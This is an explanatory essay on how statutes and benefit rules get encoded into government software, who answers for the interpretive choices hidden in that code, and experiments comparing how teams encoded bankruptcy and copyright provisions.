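# What goes wrong when policy is translated into code and nobody answers for the interpretation

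## How a legal rule becomes software

Governments use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, how much tax a household owes and which debts to collect. The rules for those decisions are first written for people to read, in statutes, regulations and policy manuals. Before a computer can apply a legal or policy rule, somebody has to rewrite it as a program, which is called an *encoding*. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or largely on its own. Schartum (2016), in *Law and algorithms in the public domain*, traces Norway's first fully automated legal decisions, made without any human assessment, to a housing benefit system of 1972.

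Legal text rarely specifies everything a program needs. A statute can refer to a "week" without defining how many days it has. A caseworker may go years without needing to know, but a programmer calculating a weekly benefit has to decide whether it is seven days, six or five. Picking one is an *interpretive choice*, a decision between readings that the text leaves open. It is a *silent choice* when nobody records it or shows it to anyone entitled to make it. The choice's *owner* is the named official or body with the legal authority to settle it and the duty to answer for it, and is often not the programmer.

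### Written rules and learned patterns

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes rules-based systems as programs that apply policy to a set of facts. Programmers put the policy into a "rules base", often called the decision tables, and a "rules engine" supplies the logic for working through them. By contrast, *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger) defines machine learning as software that performs tasks without explicit instructions, relying on patterns and inference.

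Suppose an agency pays a benefit to people who care for a child at least half the time. In a rules-based system, a line of code checks whether the care amounts to half, and an auditor can compare that line with the statute. The agency could instead train a model on old claims to predict which new claims an official would have approved. That model has no line defining "half", so the auditor has to feed it made-up cases and infer a rule from its outputs. Those outputs depend on which old claims the builders chose and how officials decided them, mistakes included.

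Agencies also combine the two, for example by using a model to select claims for checking and a rules-based program to calculate payments. Many add data matching, which compares databases to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. A correct rule can still produce a wrong payment if the program matches someone to a stranger's record. The encoded law that Schartum describes, mostly in welfare, pensions and tax, is rules-based, and the path from text to code is easiest to follow in rules-based systems.

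### From statute to decision letter

Legislators and their drafters write the statute. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, point out that a statute with an if/then structure translates easily into algorithms and decision trees. Other statutes only list the interests an official must weigh, which gives the official *discretion*, the power to choose the outcome in each case. Even if/then rules use undefined terms, and Schartum's examples include "annual income", "cohabitant" and "retired person". Drafters may also leave it unclear whether two conditions must both hold or one is enough.

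Ministries and agencies add detail by regulation, in some countries after asking the public for comments. Agency policy staff then write a manual for the people who handle claims, and the manual can fill gaps in the statute. For example, Australia's child support legislation does not define "ongoing daily care", but the Department of Social Services tells staff in its guide that they will generally work out care from the number of nights a child spends with each person.

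Information also gets lost in manuals. In the United States, the federal government sets the baseline rules for food stamps (officially SNAP), and each state varies them. Digital Government Hub's *Exploring Rules Communication* (2023) describes how these rules are published. Federal officials issue the yearly income limits as PDFs. Maine put its rules in a 174-page Word document without internal links, and Georgia made readers download each chapter separately. Outside groups that build eligibility calculators each keep their own database of state rules, and none claims that its database is complete and accurate.

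The next step is the requirements document, the agency's description of what the software must do. In Norway, according to Schartum, a project team of agency staff and outside experts usually writes it, often putting the rules in pseudocode, a half-formal language between prose and programming. The team cannot leave what Schartum calls "blank spots", and it also has to find data. A team that wants to identify retired people automatically will look at which pension registers a computer can read. It may then define a "retired person" as someone listed in some combination of those registers, so that the term's meaning depends partly on the state of the government's databases.

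*Representing Law as Code*, a teaching text from Suffolk LIT Lab, a legal technology group, explains that lawyers learn to apply law to one set of facts, whereas an encoder has to apply it to every possible set at once. The lab advises having a subject expert write each rule as a plain "if A and B, then C" before a developer codes it. It warns that experts leave out working rules so familiar that they have never written them down. The demands of software can also influence the policy itself. Citron reports an account from Massachusetts in which technology specialists talked agency officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate.

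In the United States, the programmers who write the code typically work for a private vendor, often alongside government technology staff. Citron worries that they seldom know the policy area. Her example is the rule that limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps. It has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions, which in turn refer to others, and a programmer may be tempted to encode only the three-month limit. The code can also become outdated. Digital Government Hub found that a benefits database at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta had some rules written directly into the program, so a change in the law meant editing the code as well as the data files.

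Applicants see only a form, and the form can block a valid claim even when the rule behind it is encoded correctly. In 2005, according to a legal petition that Citron cites, the menu on Florida's online benefits application had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf. The online form was the only way to apply, so relatives could not claim what state law allowed them, and eligibility workers could not override the menu. The state settled the case and agreed to fix the form. New York City's system had no menu entry for one category of abused immigrants who qualified for food stamps, and in 2006 a federal court ordered the city's agencies to fix the problem.

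The last document is the decision letter. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny, 2025), a thesis on California's food assistance programme, addresses the problem that the explanations automated eligibility systems generate often fail to reflect the legal rules that authorize the decision. This matters because the letter is usually the only part of the chain a claimant sees.

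### One rule, three programs

Under an invented rule, a carer who has a child "for at least half of the month" receives €200. In July, which has 31 days, a child arrives at Ana's home on the evening of the 3rd and leaves on the morning of the 18th. The child spends the rest of the month with Ben. Ana has the child for 15 nights, and for all or part of 16 calendar days.

| What the program counts | Ana | Ben | Who receives €200 |
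| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nights, as a share of the month | 15 of 31 (48.4%) | 16 of 31 (51.6%) | Ben |
| Calendar days touched, as a share of the month | 16 of 31 (51.6%) | 17 of 31 (54.8%) | Both |
| Nights, against a fixed threshold of 15 | 15 | 16 | Both |

All three programs are defensible readings of the same words. Counting days pays both carers because the handover days, the 3rd and the 18th, count for each of them. A programmer who chose to count days may have assumed, without noticing, that the legislature meant to pay two people for one child. The fixed threshold probably comes from someone who thought of a month as 30 days. It is lenient in July and strict in a 28-day February, when a carer who has the child for 14 nights, exactly half the month, gets nothing.

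In code, the first reading might look like this:

`if nights_in_care / days_in_month >= 0.5: pay(200)`

Someone reading that line cannot tell that anybody considered counting days. If the programmer had mistakenly typed `>` instead of `>=`, a tester could have caught the error by comparing the code with the statute, since "at least half" includes exactly half. That comparison would not catch the choice of nights, because the statute does not mention nights or days. Ana might read in her letter that she did not have the child for at least half of July. That repeats the rule but omits the count, which is the only thing she could dispute.

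If 3,000 carers have a calendar like Ana's, the choice between nights and days moves €600,000 a month.

US tax officials faced nearly the same question and settled it in public. For some purposes, the custodial parent is the one with custody for "the greater portion of the calendar year". In 2007 the Internal Revenue Service proposed to measure this by counting nights. Commenters asked whether the test was where the child is at midnight or where the child sleeps, which year the night of 31 December belongs to, and how to treat a parent who works nights and looks after the child all day. The final regulations, issued in July 2008, use where the child sleeps, assign each night to the year in which it begins, and make an exception for parents who work at night. The officials rejected one commenter's proposal to treat the count as a presumption that a parent could rebut, because that would add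 complexity and disputes. Anyone who encodes the regulation can cite a published reason for each of these choices.

In Australia the legislature itself chose how to measure care. Section 35J(1) of the Family Assistance Act bases actual care on the number of nights, as the country's Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) has set out. Whoever writes the code also needs a rule for turning nights into a percentage. In *Determining percentage of care*, the Department of Social Services instructs staff to divide the nights by the days in the care period, then round down any result below 50% and round up the rest. In its worked case, a father has his children for 127 nights of the year, or 34.8%. This is rounded down to 34%, below the 35% minimum for the child-related part of the payment, so the mother gets all of that part. Either rounding to the nearest whole number or one more night of care would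 have put him at 35%.

### Why scale matters

Suppose 300 caseworkers handle those 3,000 boundary carers by hand, ten each. If the rule means days but one caseworker counts nights, ten carers lose a total of €2,000 a month. A program that counts nights refuses all 3,000 every month until someone changes it. The caseworker's error is also easier to notice, because a neighbour with the same calendar and a different caseworker gets paid, whereas the program refuses both.

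Schartum contrasts code with the circular letters that agencies have long sent to their staff. A circular is usually written after problems have come up in practice, and an official can ignore it. Code is written before the first case arrives, and in Schartum's words "machines do not disobey or forget". This affected British claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Some people who lived alone but still had a joint tenancy, often because a partner had left, received help with only half their rent. The government fixed this by changing the online claims process, according to the Law Gazette, so the correction applied as widely as the error had.

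Caseworkers could be arbitrary too, so replacing them with software did not necessarily make decisions worse. In Bovens and Zouridis's history of Dutch student grants, officials once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head refused students he had seen arriving by car. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, its officers mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, the computer made the decision and printed it, and a person looked at the file only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them.

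They argue that the power to interpret vague legal terms has moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, whose interpretation applies to everyone. In the Dutch student grant system, these staff encoded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it.

### Rules as Code

Each organisation that needs a rule in software tends to translate it separately. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020), a guide for public servants, compares the lawyers and developers who do this work to "modems", and argues that the repetition causes errors and inconsistencies. It proposes *Rules as Code*, in which governments publish an official machine-readable version of rules, ideally drafted along with the text. The idea grew out of trials in New Zealand and France. In its modest form, a government encodes existing laws and lets businesses and other agencies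 use the result. In the more ambitious form, which governments have tested less, policy staff, legal drafters and programmers write the text and the code together.

The OECD expects an official version to reduce or even remove the need for interpretation between text and code. That seems right for the businesses and agencies that use it, since they would no longer have to guess. But someone in government would still have to decide whether Ana's benefit depends on nights or days, though only once and before publication, while the drafters could still change the wording. The OECD lists who should lead that work as an open question for governments.

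## Interpretive choices and who may settle them

Whoever encodes Ana's benefit has to choose between nights and days. They also have to choose a programming language and a date format, which requires no legal authority. So an agency first needs a way to tell which decisions in a program are interpretive choices.

Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004), an explainer for law students, calls the law determinate for a case when exactly one outcome is legally acceptable, and underdeterminate when the law rules out some outcomes but leaves more than one. An interpretive choice arises when the text leaves more than one acceptable outcome for a case the program will handle, because the program must still produce one of them.

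A rule can give a clear answer for almost everyone and still leave a choice of interpretation. If a child has one unbroken stay with a carer in July, arriving in the evening and leaving in the morning, the three programs for Ana's benefit give the same result unless the stay lasts exactly 15 nights. If the child instead makes four separate visits of three nights each, the visits total 12 nights (38.7% of the month) but touch 16 calendar days (51.6%), so the program that counts days pays the carer and the other two do not. A drafter who tried the rule on a few typical families could easily miss both cases.

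### Bugs, policy decisions and discretion

A *bug* is code that departs from a settled reading of the rule. Grimmelmann (2023), in *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, shows why that reading has to come from outside the code. He treats programs as texts that people interpret, much as lawyers interpret statutes, and he separates three things a program can mean:

- Its *naive functional meaning* is whatever happens when it runs on a particular computer on a particular occasion. On this theory, a cash machine that pays out $1,000 to anyone who holds down the right six buttons owes them the money.
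- Its *literal functional meaning* is what it would do on a computer that works correctly.
- Its *ordinary functional meaning* is what reasonable people in the programmer's position would expect it to do if it had no bugs.

Grimmelmann imagines a program that should draw an octagon but draws an eight-pointed star because the programmer typed 135 degrees instead of 45. The program's literal meaning is a star, and its ordinary meaning is an octagon. Only someone who knows that the program was meant to draw an octagon can recognize the star as a bug.

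In reply to the essay, Marieke Huisman, a professor of software reliability, writes that computer scientists separate what a program should compute from how it computes it, and then try to prove that the two match. That works well for octagons, but whoever wrote the specification for Ana's benefit would still have to choose between counting nights and counting days, and the proof would show only that the code followed that choice. Grimmelmann's test, which relies on the expectations of a technical community, has a similar limit here. Programmers may well agree about what a colleague meant, but they have no authority over what "half of the month" means in law.

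The Dutch student grant system, which used a reading of travel expenses that a court later rejected, is hard to classify as a case of interpretive choice or a bug. If the text allowed more than one reading, the designers made an interpretive choice, because no reading had been settled yet. Once the court settled the question, any program still using the old reading had a bug, even though nobody had changed the code. An agency that never recorded the choice would have trouble finding the line to fix.

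Even if the law always contained one right answer about travel expenses, somebody had to give an answer before the system could run. A lawyer might argue that the court declared what the law had meant all along, so the code was wrong from the start. Capps (2025) gives that argument some support. Most scholars think the law "runs out" in a significant range of cases, but Capps argues that they have not worked through the philosophical problems this raises.

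In a *policy decision*, someone changes the rule. Bovens and Zouridis describe how, until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. The Netherlands then moved traffic offences into administrative law, with cameras, fixed fines and a central collection agency. The law no longer allows a missing sign to lower the fine. Programmers did not choose the software's rigidity. Politicians approved the changes, although Bovens and Zouridis add that nobody openly debated whether they were desirable.

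The border is harder to draw when an agency changes its interpretation. Suppose an agency has counted days for ten years and switches to nights to save money. The statute is the same and permits both readings, yet some carers lose €200 a month, as they might if parliament had raised the threshold. US administrative law has a version of this problem. An agency can issue an *interpretative rule*, which clarifies an existing norm, without consulting anyone. To create a binding norm, it generally has to go through *notice and comment*, which means publishing the rule, inviting comments and responding to them. Citron points out that closed code makes it difficult to tell whether an agency has clarified a norm or created one.

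Citron suggests looking at how consistently an agency follows its reading. A federal court once treated a policy statement as a binding rule because the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases, and software can apply a distorted policy in hundreds of thousands of cases. Consistency alone isn't enough, though, because a program that encodes the statute faithfully also follows it every time. A better sign is a change from the agency's earlier reading. According to Citron, a state agency that substantially changes its interpretation of a rule usually has to give notice and take comments. By that test, the original choice of days was an interpretive choice, and the switch to nights is a policy decision.

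Where the law grants *discretion*, an official judges each case. Florida limits how long people can receive cash assistance but allows extensions for "hardship". An eligibility worker interviews the applicant by telephone, decides whether there is hardship, and types the answer into the state's benefits software, which does not define the word.

Citron's account of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, is a hard case. State policy might generally cover ten services, with more in exceptional circumstances. When a provider bills for twelve, some systems pay for ten without checking for such circumstances, and the provider can then ask for a human review. The discretion still exists, but somebody has interpreted "generally ten" as "ten unless the provider complains". Delaying the judgement in this way probably favours providers with staff to file appeals. The designer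 could instead have encoded a list of diagnoses that count as exceptional. Providers would get a faster answer and could inspect the list, but the exception exists for patients whose problems nobody thought to list, and they would lose out.

### Kinds of interpretive choice

The examples in this table are invented. An *evidence default* is what a system assumes about a person when proof is missing.

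| Kind of choice | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Sentence structure | A grant goes to "students and carers with incomes under €800". Does the limit apply to students? |
| Vague term | Does a partner who stays four nights a week count as a "cohabitant"? |
| Missing case | A benefit ends on the claimant's 18th birthday. Which day is that for someone born on 29 February? |
| Time period | A worker paid every four weeks gets two wages in one calendar month. Has her monthly income doubled? |
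| Rounding | A benefit of €100 a year, paid monthly, comes to €99.96 if the program rounds each payment down to the cent and €100.08 if it rounds up. |
| Evidence default | A payslip is missing. Does the system assume last month's wage or refuse the claim? |
| What the form asks | The form asks "Do you live with your spouse?" A couple have separated but cannot afford to move out. |

When a provision's sentence structure is ambiguous in several independent places, the number of possible readings multiplies. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) mentions a two-sentence provision in which a scholar found forty-eight readings, some stronger than others. Four independent two-way ambiguities and one three-way ambiguity would be enough to produce that many (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48).

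Vague terms are a harder problem. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but fluent English speakers can disagree about whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*. Drafters can reduce it but cannot remove it, because they cannot foresee every case. Replacing "vehicles" with "cars, lorries and motorcycles" makes it clear that bicycles are allowed, but leaves doubt about later inventions. A judge can wait to rule on roller skates until a case arises, but a programmer has to decide in advance or write a branch that sends doubtful cases to a person.

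A lawyer who reads the statute closely will probably notice "cohabitant" and may notice the doubtful "students and carers". But the lawyer could read it ten times without noticing a default for missing evidence, because the statute may not mention missing payslips. Reading the statute would not have revealed Florida's missing menu option for relatives either, since the problem was in the form. These choices also affect who bears the financial risk. If the system refuses a claim whenever a payslip is missing, the claimant loses out when the employer is late. If it assumes last month's wage, the treasury risks overpaying.

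### Is some law determinate enough to compute?

Surden (2011), in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, argues that legal determinacy varies with context, so it makes little sense to ask whether law in general is determinate. Given a car's speed and a limit of 65 miles per hour, a program can flag a violation by roughly the same steps as a lawyer. At the other extreme, in one study he cites, constitutional law experts correctly predicted only 59% of US Supreme Court decisions. He concludes that computers can reach legal conclusions only where outcomes are relatively determinate, and even there only under particular conditions.

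He explains the variation by the number of choices open to officials. They may be able to choose which laws apply, how to apply them, whether to make an exception and whether to review a decision at all. Each choice makes the outcome harder to predict. His main example is US personal income tax, where programs such as TurboTax apply encoded tax law to the user's answers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) routinely accepts the results. This works partly because of the wording of the tax code and partly because officials, by custom, rarely use their power to challenge taxpayers for relying on a fixed set of provisions, regulations and published interpretations.

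Surden thinks lawmakers could make more of the law computable by adopting what he calls meta-rules, which limit officials' choices in advance. He does not recommend doing so everywhere, because it can reduce flexibility and fairness, and he thinks the determinate contexts are probably a fairly small share of the law. Even speeding is not perfectly determinate. He notes that under a companion rule in New York, drivers below the limit can still break the law.

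Critics reply that encoding a rule always involves interpreting it. Burdon and colleagues trace how that view gained ground. In 1986, the researchers who encoded the British Nationality Act reported "little difficulty" in resolving its ambiguities. A year later, a team that encoded British benefits law accepted that other interpretations were possible, but did not treat accuracy as critical to the experiment. More recent writers, including the New Zealand researchers Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, contend that all rules in natural language need human interpretation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites further work on how encoding exposes interpretive choices, including experiments with trained coders.

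Burdon and colleagues also point out that reading for plain meaning, which some supporters of Rules as Code say is all they do, is itself one method of interpretation among several. Since a landmark case in 1998, Australian courts have preferred to read provisions in context, so a coder who reads literally by default has chosen a method that a court might not use. The team ran into this difficulty with a 2019 Australian act on the design and sale of financial products. The act proved hard to encode, even though its drafters might have been expected to have encoding partly in mind, since Australian financial firms already automate much of their compliance work.

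*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) presents a method for turning legal provisions into Python code. It argues that legal text suits deterministic translation because the logical links between its obligations, exceptions and definitions are well defined, but concedes that the code is a structured abstraction of the text and not a full equivalent. These points are compatible because a translation can record that an exception applies to cohabitants without settling who is a cohabitant.

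The critics are right that even "65 miles per hour" needs interpreting, since somebody has to decide how to treat a reading of 65.4. But if every line of code counts as an interpretation in the same sense, an agency cannot tell the choice that shifts €600,000 a month from the hundreds that make no difference. Surden's approach helps to identify the lines that competent readers would all interpret the same way, which don't need long deliberation.

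His measure has its own weakness, though, because he defines determinacy as people's ability to predict the outcome, and they can predict it simply because everyone defers to the software. If Ana's agency counts nights for ten years and no carer ever learns that days were possible, her result becomes very predictable, even if nobody with authority ever chose nights. With tax returns, the IRS holds back, and it has the authority to decide what people owe, whereas carers who do not know that a choice exists have not accepted anything.

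*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) takes the question beyond benefits to Italy's electoral law, using data from the 2022 general election. The study finds that the law's text is ambiguous, even though a formula for turning votes into seats seems ideal for code. Outcomes diverge because each implementer has to interpret the text afresh.

### Who has to answer for a choice

Mark Bovens, who wrote about the Dutch grants with Zouridis, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Either party can be a person or an agency, and the forum can even be the general public (Bovens, 2005). The process starts with the actor informing the forum about what it did, so an undisclosed interpretive choice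 fails at the first step.

*Interpretive accountability* applies the idea to encodings. It means that each interpretive choice is recorded, supported by reasons, open to challenge and assigned to an owner. In the case of Ana's benefit, that means knowing who was allowed to choose nights, who has to explain the choice and to whom, and what happens if the explanation is bad.

Several bodies may be allowed to settle an interpretive choice. The legislature can amend the statute, a minister can often make a regulation, and the agency can adopt a reading for its own use until a court rejects it. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) observes that in some jurisdictions only the judiciary can give an authentic interpretation, and only of provisions that somebody has disputed in court. Most choices in a large program will never reach a court, so an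 official has to take provisional responsibility for them.

Writing an interpretation into code gives it no extra legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes pairing legal provisions with programmable clauses, accepts that such a clause would carry only the authority that the enacting legislation gave it. A vendor's programmer who interprets the rule to mean nights has therefore not settled the legal question, even if the program refuses 3,000 carers a month because of that choice. The same is true of interpretations made by an AI system. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one US state agency claimed its system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If so, the system also filled in whatever those rules left open, and no official chose the interpretations.

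The owner should have to explain the interpretation. A programmer can tell Ana's tribunal that the code counts nights, but the tribunal needs someone with authority to interpret the statute to explain why counting nights is a better reading than counting days.

It is less obvious which forum should hear the explanation. Bovens and Zouridis recount how the Netherlands spent much of the twentieth century building controls on caseworkers. Superiors signed off decisions, legal staff reviewed some of them in advance, and citizens could object and then go to an administrative court without needing a lawyer. Each of these controls starts from a decision about one person. System designers draft the general rule, so Bovens and Zouridis treat their power mainly as a problem of political control. They ask who checks the designers and who holds them accountable, and they found no good answer in the agencies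 they studied. Individual appeals can still reach a designer's choice, as the travel expenses case shows, but only if someone affected challenges the result.

Citron describes the same gap in terms of rule-making. Congress lets state officials run food stamps and Medicaid, and those officials hire programmers to encode the policy. Programmers who alter a rule while encoding it make new policy for everyone it covers, although nobody delegated that power to them and the public had no chance to see the change or comment on it. She calls this a de facto delegation. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), looking back at the benefits systems of that period, attributes their wrong rules more often to mistake or inattention than to a power grab.

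Her argument doesn't distinguish bugs from interpretive choices, but it applies differently to each. If a programmer drops the exceptions to the three-month limit on food stamps, the code contradicts the published rule. If the programmer picks one of two acceptable readings, the legal complaint is weaker, because the agency may be able to call the result an interpretative rule and skip the comment procedure. But such a choice is harder to spot than a bug, as it was with Ana's nights.

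Some officials would say all this is unnecessary because the agency is always answerable. The minister answers to parliament for the department's software, whoever wrote it, and Ana can appeal against the agency without knowing which contractor wrote the line of code. They have a good point. An agency should not escape responsibility by blaming a vendor, and a list of named owners could even make matters worse if it let senior people blame a junior analyst.

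But formal responsibility does not guarantee an explanation. Citron argues that agency heads cannot meaningfully review changes that they did not propose and cannot see in the code. A minister in that position can apologise or resign, but cannot tell parliament why the program counts nights. The forum can also lack the information it needs to question the agency. When someone requested the data model of Texas's benefits system under the state's open-records law, the agency refused, arguing that the code was not public information but merely a tool for handling client data. The state's attorney general agreed, reasoning that releasing it would divulge confidential client information. Citron counters that the parts of the code containing the rules and logic hold no sensitive personal information. The Texas agency remained legally responsible for its decisions, but outsiders could not check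 which interpretations it had encoded.

The objection succeeds where an agency can say, for any disputed line, which readings it considered, why it chose one, and which official approved it. The IRS could do that for its rule on counting nights.

A more serious worry is that a single statute can generate hundreds of choices, and reviewing each one separately would be slow and mostly pointless. An agency could reasonably make one official responsible for a whole class of small choices, such as rounding payments to the cent. Someone still has to check which choices are small, because the rounding that deprived the Australian father of his child-related payment was not a small choice.

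## What happens when people encode the same law

An agency can sort small choices from large ones only if somebody notices the choices. Giving several people the same legal text and comparing the programs they write can show which choices people miss. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) did this with fifteen small teams recruited at an American university. They collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, plus transcripts of the teams' conversations, so they could often see how an error got into the code.

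### A settled rule that thirteen teams got wrong

Bankruptcy in the United States cancels many debts, but section 523(a) of the Bankruptcy Code lists exceptions. The teams worked from a short extract containing three of them: debts from fraud, embezzlement and similar wrongdoing; domestic support obligations such as child support; and education debts, unless keeping them in force would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

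Each team had up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, to build a web page that asks users about their situation and predicts whether the extract applies to them. Five programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six worked with a law student. The programmers had industry experience and no graduate training in law. The law students were in their second or third year and had done professional legal work. Everyone could search the internet, and every team finished early.

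Courts agree that the three exceptions are separate, so a correct tool has to assess each type of debt on its own and advise on all of them. Only two of the fifteen tools did, one from the nine programmer-only teams and one from the six mixed teams.

Several teams believed a fraudster could escape the debt by enrolling in school, and built that into their tools. One programmer remarked that this "doesn't seem right" but concluded that the law was written that way. Others thought anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy. Their tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing support, so a parent who also had student loans would never have learned about the hardship exception.

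These errors are bugs, since nobody disputes the correct reading. This part of the extract is determinate in Surden's sense, yet thirteen teams got it wrong, so following the advice to automate only determinate law does not prevent such errors. The programmers spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 for the law students, and most of the programmers looked up single words. One searched for "dependents", found tax law, and did not realise that bankruptcy law defines the word differently.

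Escher and colleagues conclude that including a legal expert did not lower the error rate. That is true of these fifteen teams, but six mixed teams are too few to show that law students make no difference. Even if half of all mixed teams would build a correct tool, a sample of six teams would produce at most one correct tool about 11% of the time.

### How the teams handled "undue hardship"

The extract also leaves "undue hardship" open to interpretation, because Congress did not define it and the courts have not agreed on a single test. Most federal appeals circuits follow the *Brunner* test, named after a 1987 case. Under it, the debtor must prove that repaying would rule out even a "minimal" standard of living, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in two circuits, the First and the Eighth, use a more lenient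 test and consider the debtor's resources, expenses and any other relevant circumstances. A tool that followed the courts would therefore have to apply different tests depending on where the user's case will be heard.

| What the tool did with "undue hardship" | Programmers only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left it out, so all education debt survives | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let users judge for themselves | 6 | 0 |
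| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Applied a stricter version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Told users to consult a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

None of the programmer-only teams recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous. Three of them found the *Brunner* test online, and some participants highlighted it with the cursor, but nobody discussed it or used it. The two teams that borrowed from disability law copied a definition about employers into a tool for debtors. A review process that relies on programmers to report their interpretive choices would have received no reports from these nine teams.

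All six law students saw the ambiguity, and most resolved it against the debtor. They thought computers worked best with clear rules that sort people into definite categories, so they looked for the most clear-cut version of the law. Three teams used only *Brunner*, and one of their law students preferred it, saying it was "much more specific". Two other teams combined the two tests in a way that no court does.

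Choosing *Brunner* is defensible, since most judges have to apply it. Rewriting it distorted the law more. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, which gives a program a number to compare with the user's income. But courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not living in poverty. Another team's tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although judges allow debtors small comforts, such as a television or a pet.

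An overly strict advice tool also does harm that is hard to detect, because a debtor it wrongly discourages may never apply, and then no court will see the case. When a tool wrongly encourages a debtor to apply, a judge will at least see the case and can correct the mistake.

Escher and colleagues suggest that encoding vague standards may systematically remove leniency, and they call for studies in other areas of law. Their evidence comes from five tools that law students at one university built to encode a single phrase, so the pattern could be peculiar to bankruptcy or to the students' training. But the explanation seems plausible more generally. People who believe that code needs a number will look for an existing one, and in welfare and debt law the most readily available number is often a poverty threshold.

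### What got lost between lawyer and programmer

In the mixed teams, the law student interpreted the statute and the programmer wrote the code. Programmers often made mistakes when repeating spoken instructions back, so five of the six teams wrote the design down. Most used an outline of questions with instructions for each answer, and one law student drew a flowchart.

Some of these documents left out what the programmer most needed to know. One outline did not specify whether the tool should stop or go on to the next question after a user answered "yes" to the third. Several law students gave no instructions for a user with more than one kind of debt. One flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, so it never reached child support or student loans. Several law students had explained the law correctly in conversation, which suggests that the errors often came from writing the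 design rather than from misunderstanding the statute.

The programmers then treated the document as final and tended to follow it even after the law student had corrected it aloud. When one law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer pointed to the outline and said that any problem must lie in the questions. The law student could not express the correction in the outline's terms, and the team left the tool as it was. The programmer working from the flowchart lost more information by removing some of its messages and connections and adding others.

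Testing could have caught much of this. A law student could have invented a debtor who owed both child support and student loans, and typed in that debtor's answers. But in half the mixed teams the law student did not help test the tool, apparently because testing looked like a technical job. One team found an error, but it did not reappear when the programmer reran the tool with slightly different inputs, and the law student agreed to submit the tool.

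The mixed team that built a correct tool, by contrast, came back to the statute several times. The law student read aloud from court decisions about debtors in trouble, which led the programmer to ask questions that changed the design. The law student also learned roughly how the code worked. When the student proposed dropping a design with twelve responses because it would take too much typing, the programmer explained that the program could assemble the responses itself. The student wrote the final instructions in pseudocode, with explicit "if" and "else if" branches, and the finished tool built its answer by joining the advice on each type of debt.

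That team still used a strict version of the hardship test. The only mixed team that did not, because it sent users to a lawyer instead, got the structure of the three exceptions wrong. So none of the fifteen tools had both the right structure and a hardship test that matched the courts'.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether court clerks without legal training could use the tool they had built to decide real cases. Fifteen of the 19 programmers agreed, but none of the six law students did. Two of the four programmers who did not agree had discussed the law at length with their partners, including one from the mixed team with the correct structure. An agency that asks its developers whether a system is ready may therefore find that those who know least about the law are the most confident.

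### Measuring agreement between coders

The law students in that experiment all depended on someone else to write the code. *Digital Distortions arising when Encoding Regulation* (Huggins, Witt and Burdon, 2024) describes an Australian experiment in which three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of the country's Copyright Act themselves. They had already worked together on a larger encoding project and shared its conventions, so they were more likely to agree than strangers would have been.

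In the first week, the three separately encoded the exceptions that let people use copyright material for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news. Before starting the second week's work, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of *atoms*, the named true-or-false statements from which they built their rules. An atom might record that someone is a person, or that a use of a work is for research. They then encoded different sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it.

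The researchers measured the similarity between two coders' work by dividing the number of atoms they had in common by the average number they had written. If one coder wrote 40 atoms and another wrote 60, and five were the same, their similarity would be 5 / 50, or 10%. The researchers did the same for complete rules. They also repeated the calculation after cleaning the files by standardising capital letters and verb tenses, dropping words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

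| Average similarity | Week 1, as submitted | Week 1, cleaned | Week 2, as submitted | Week 2, cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atoms | 4.27% | 39.62% | 57.64% | 84.86% |
| Rules | 0% | 16.85% | 1.01% | 38.72% |

The rise from 4.27% to 57.64% is weaker evidence that the meeting succeeded than it seems. A large part of the increase only shows that the coders used the shared list of atoms they had just written. The rules, which determine what follows from what, hardly became more similar until the researchers cleaned them. The two weeks also covered different sections of the Act, and the second set may have been easier to agree on.

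Comparisons within a single week are safer because the law stays the same. Much of the apparent disagreement in the first week was about spelling and format, since cleaning alone raised the similarity of atoms by 35 percentage points.

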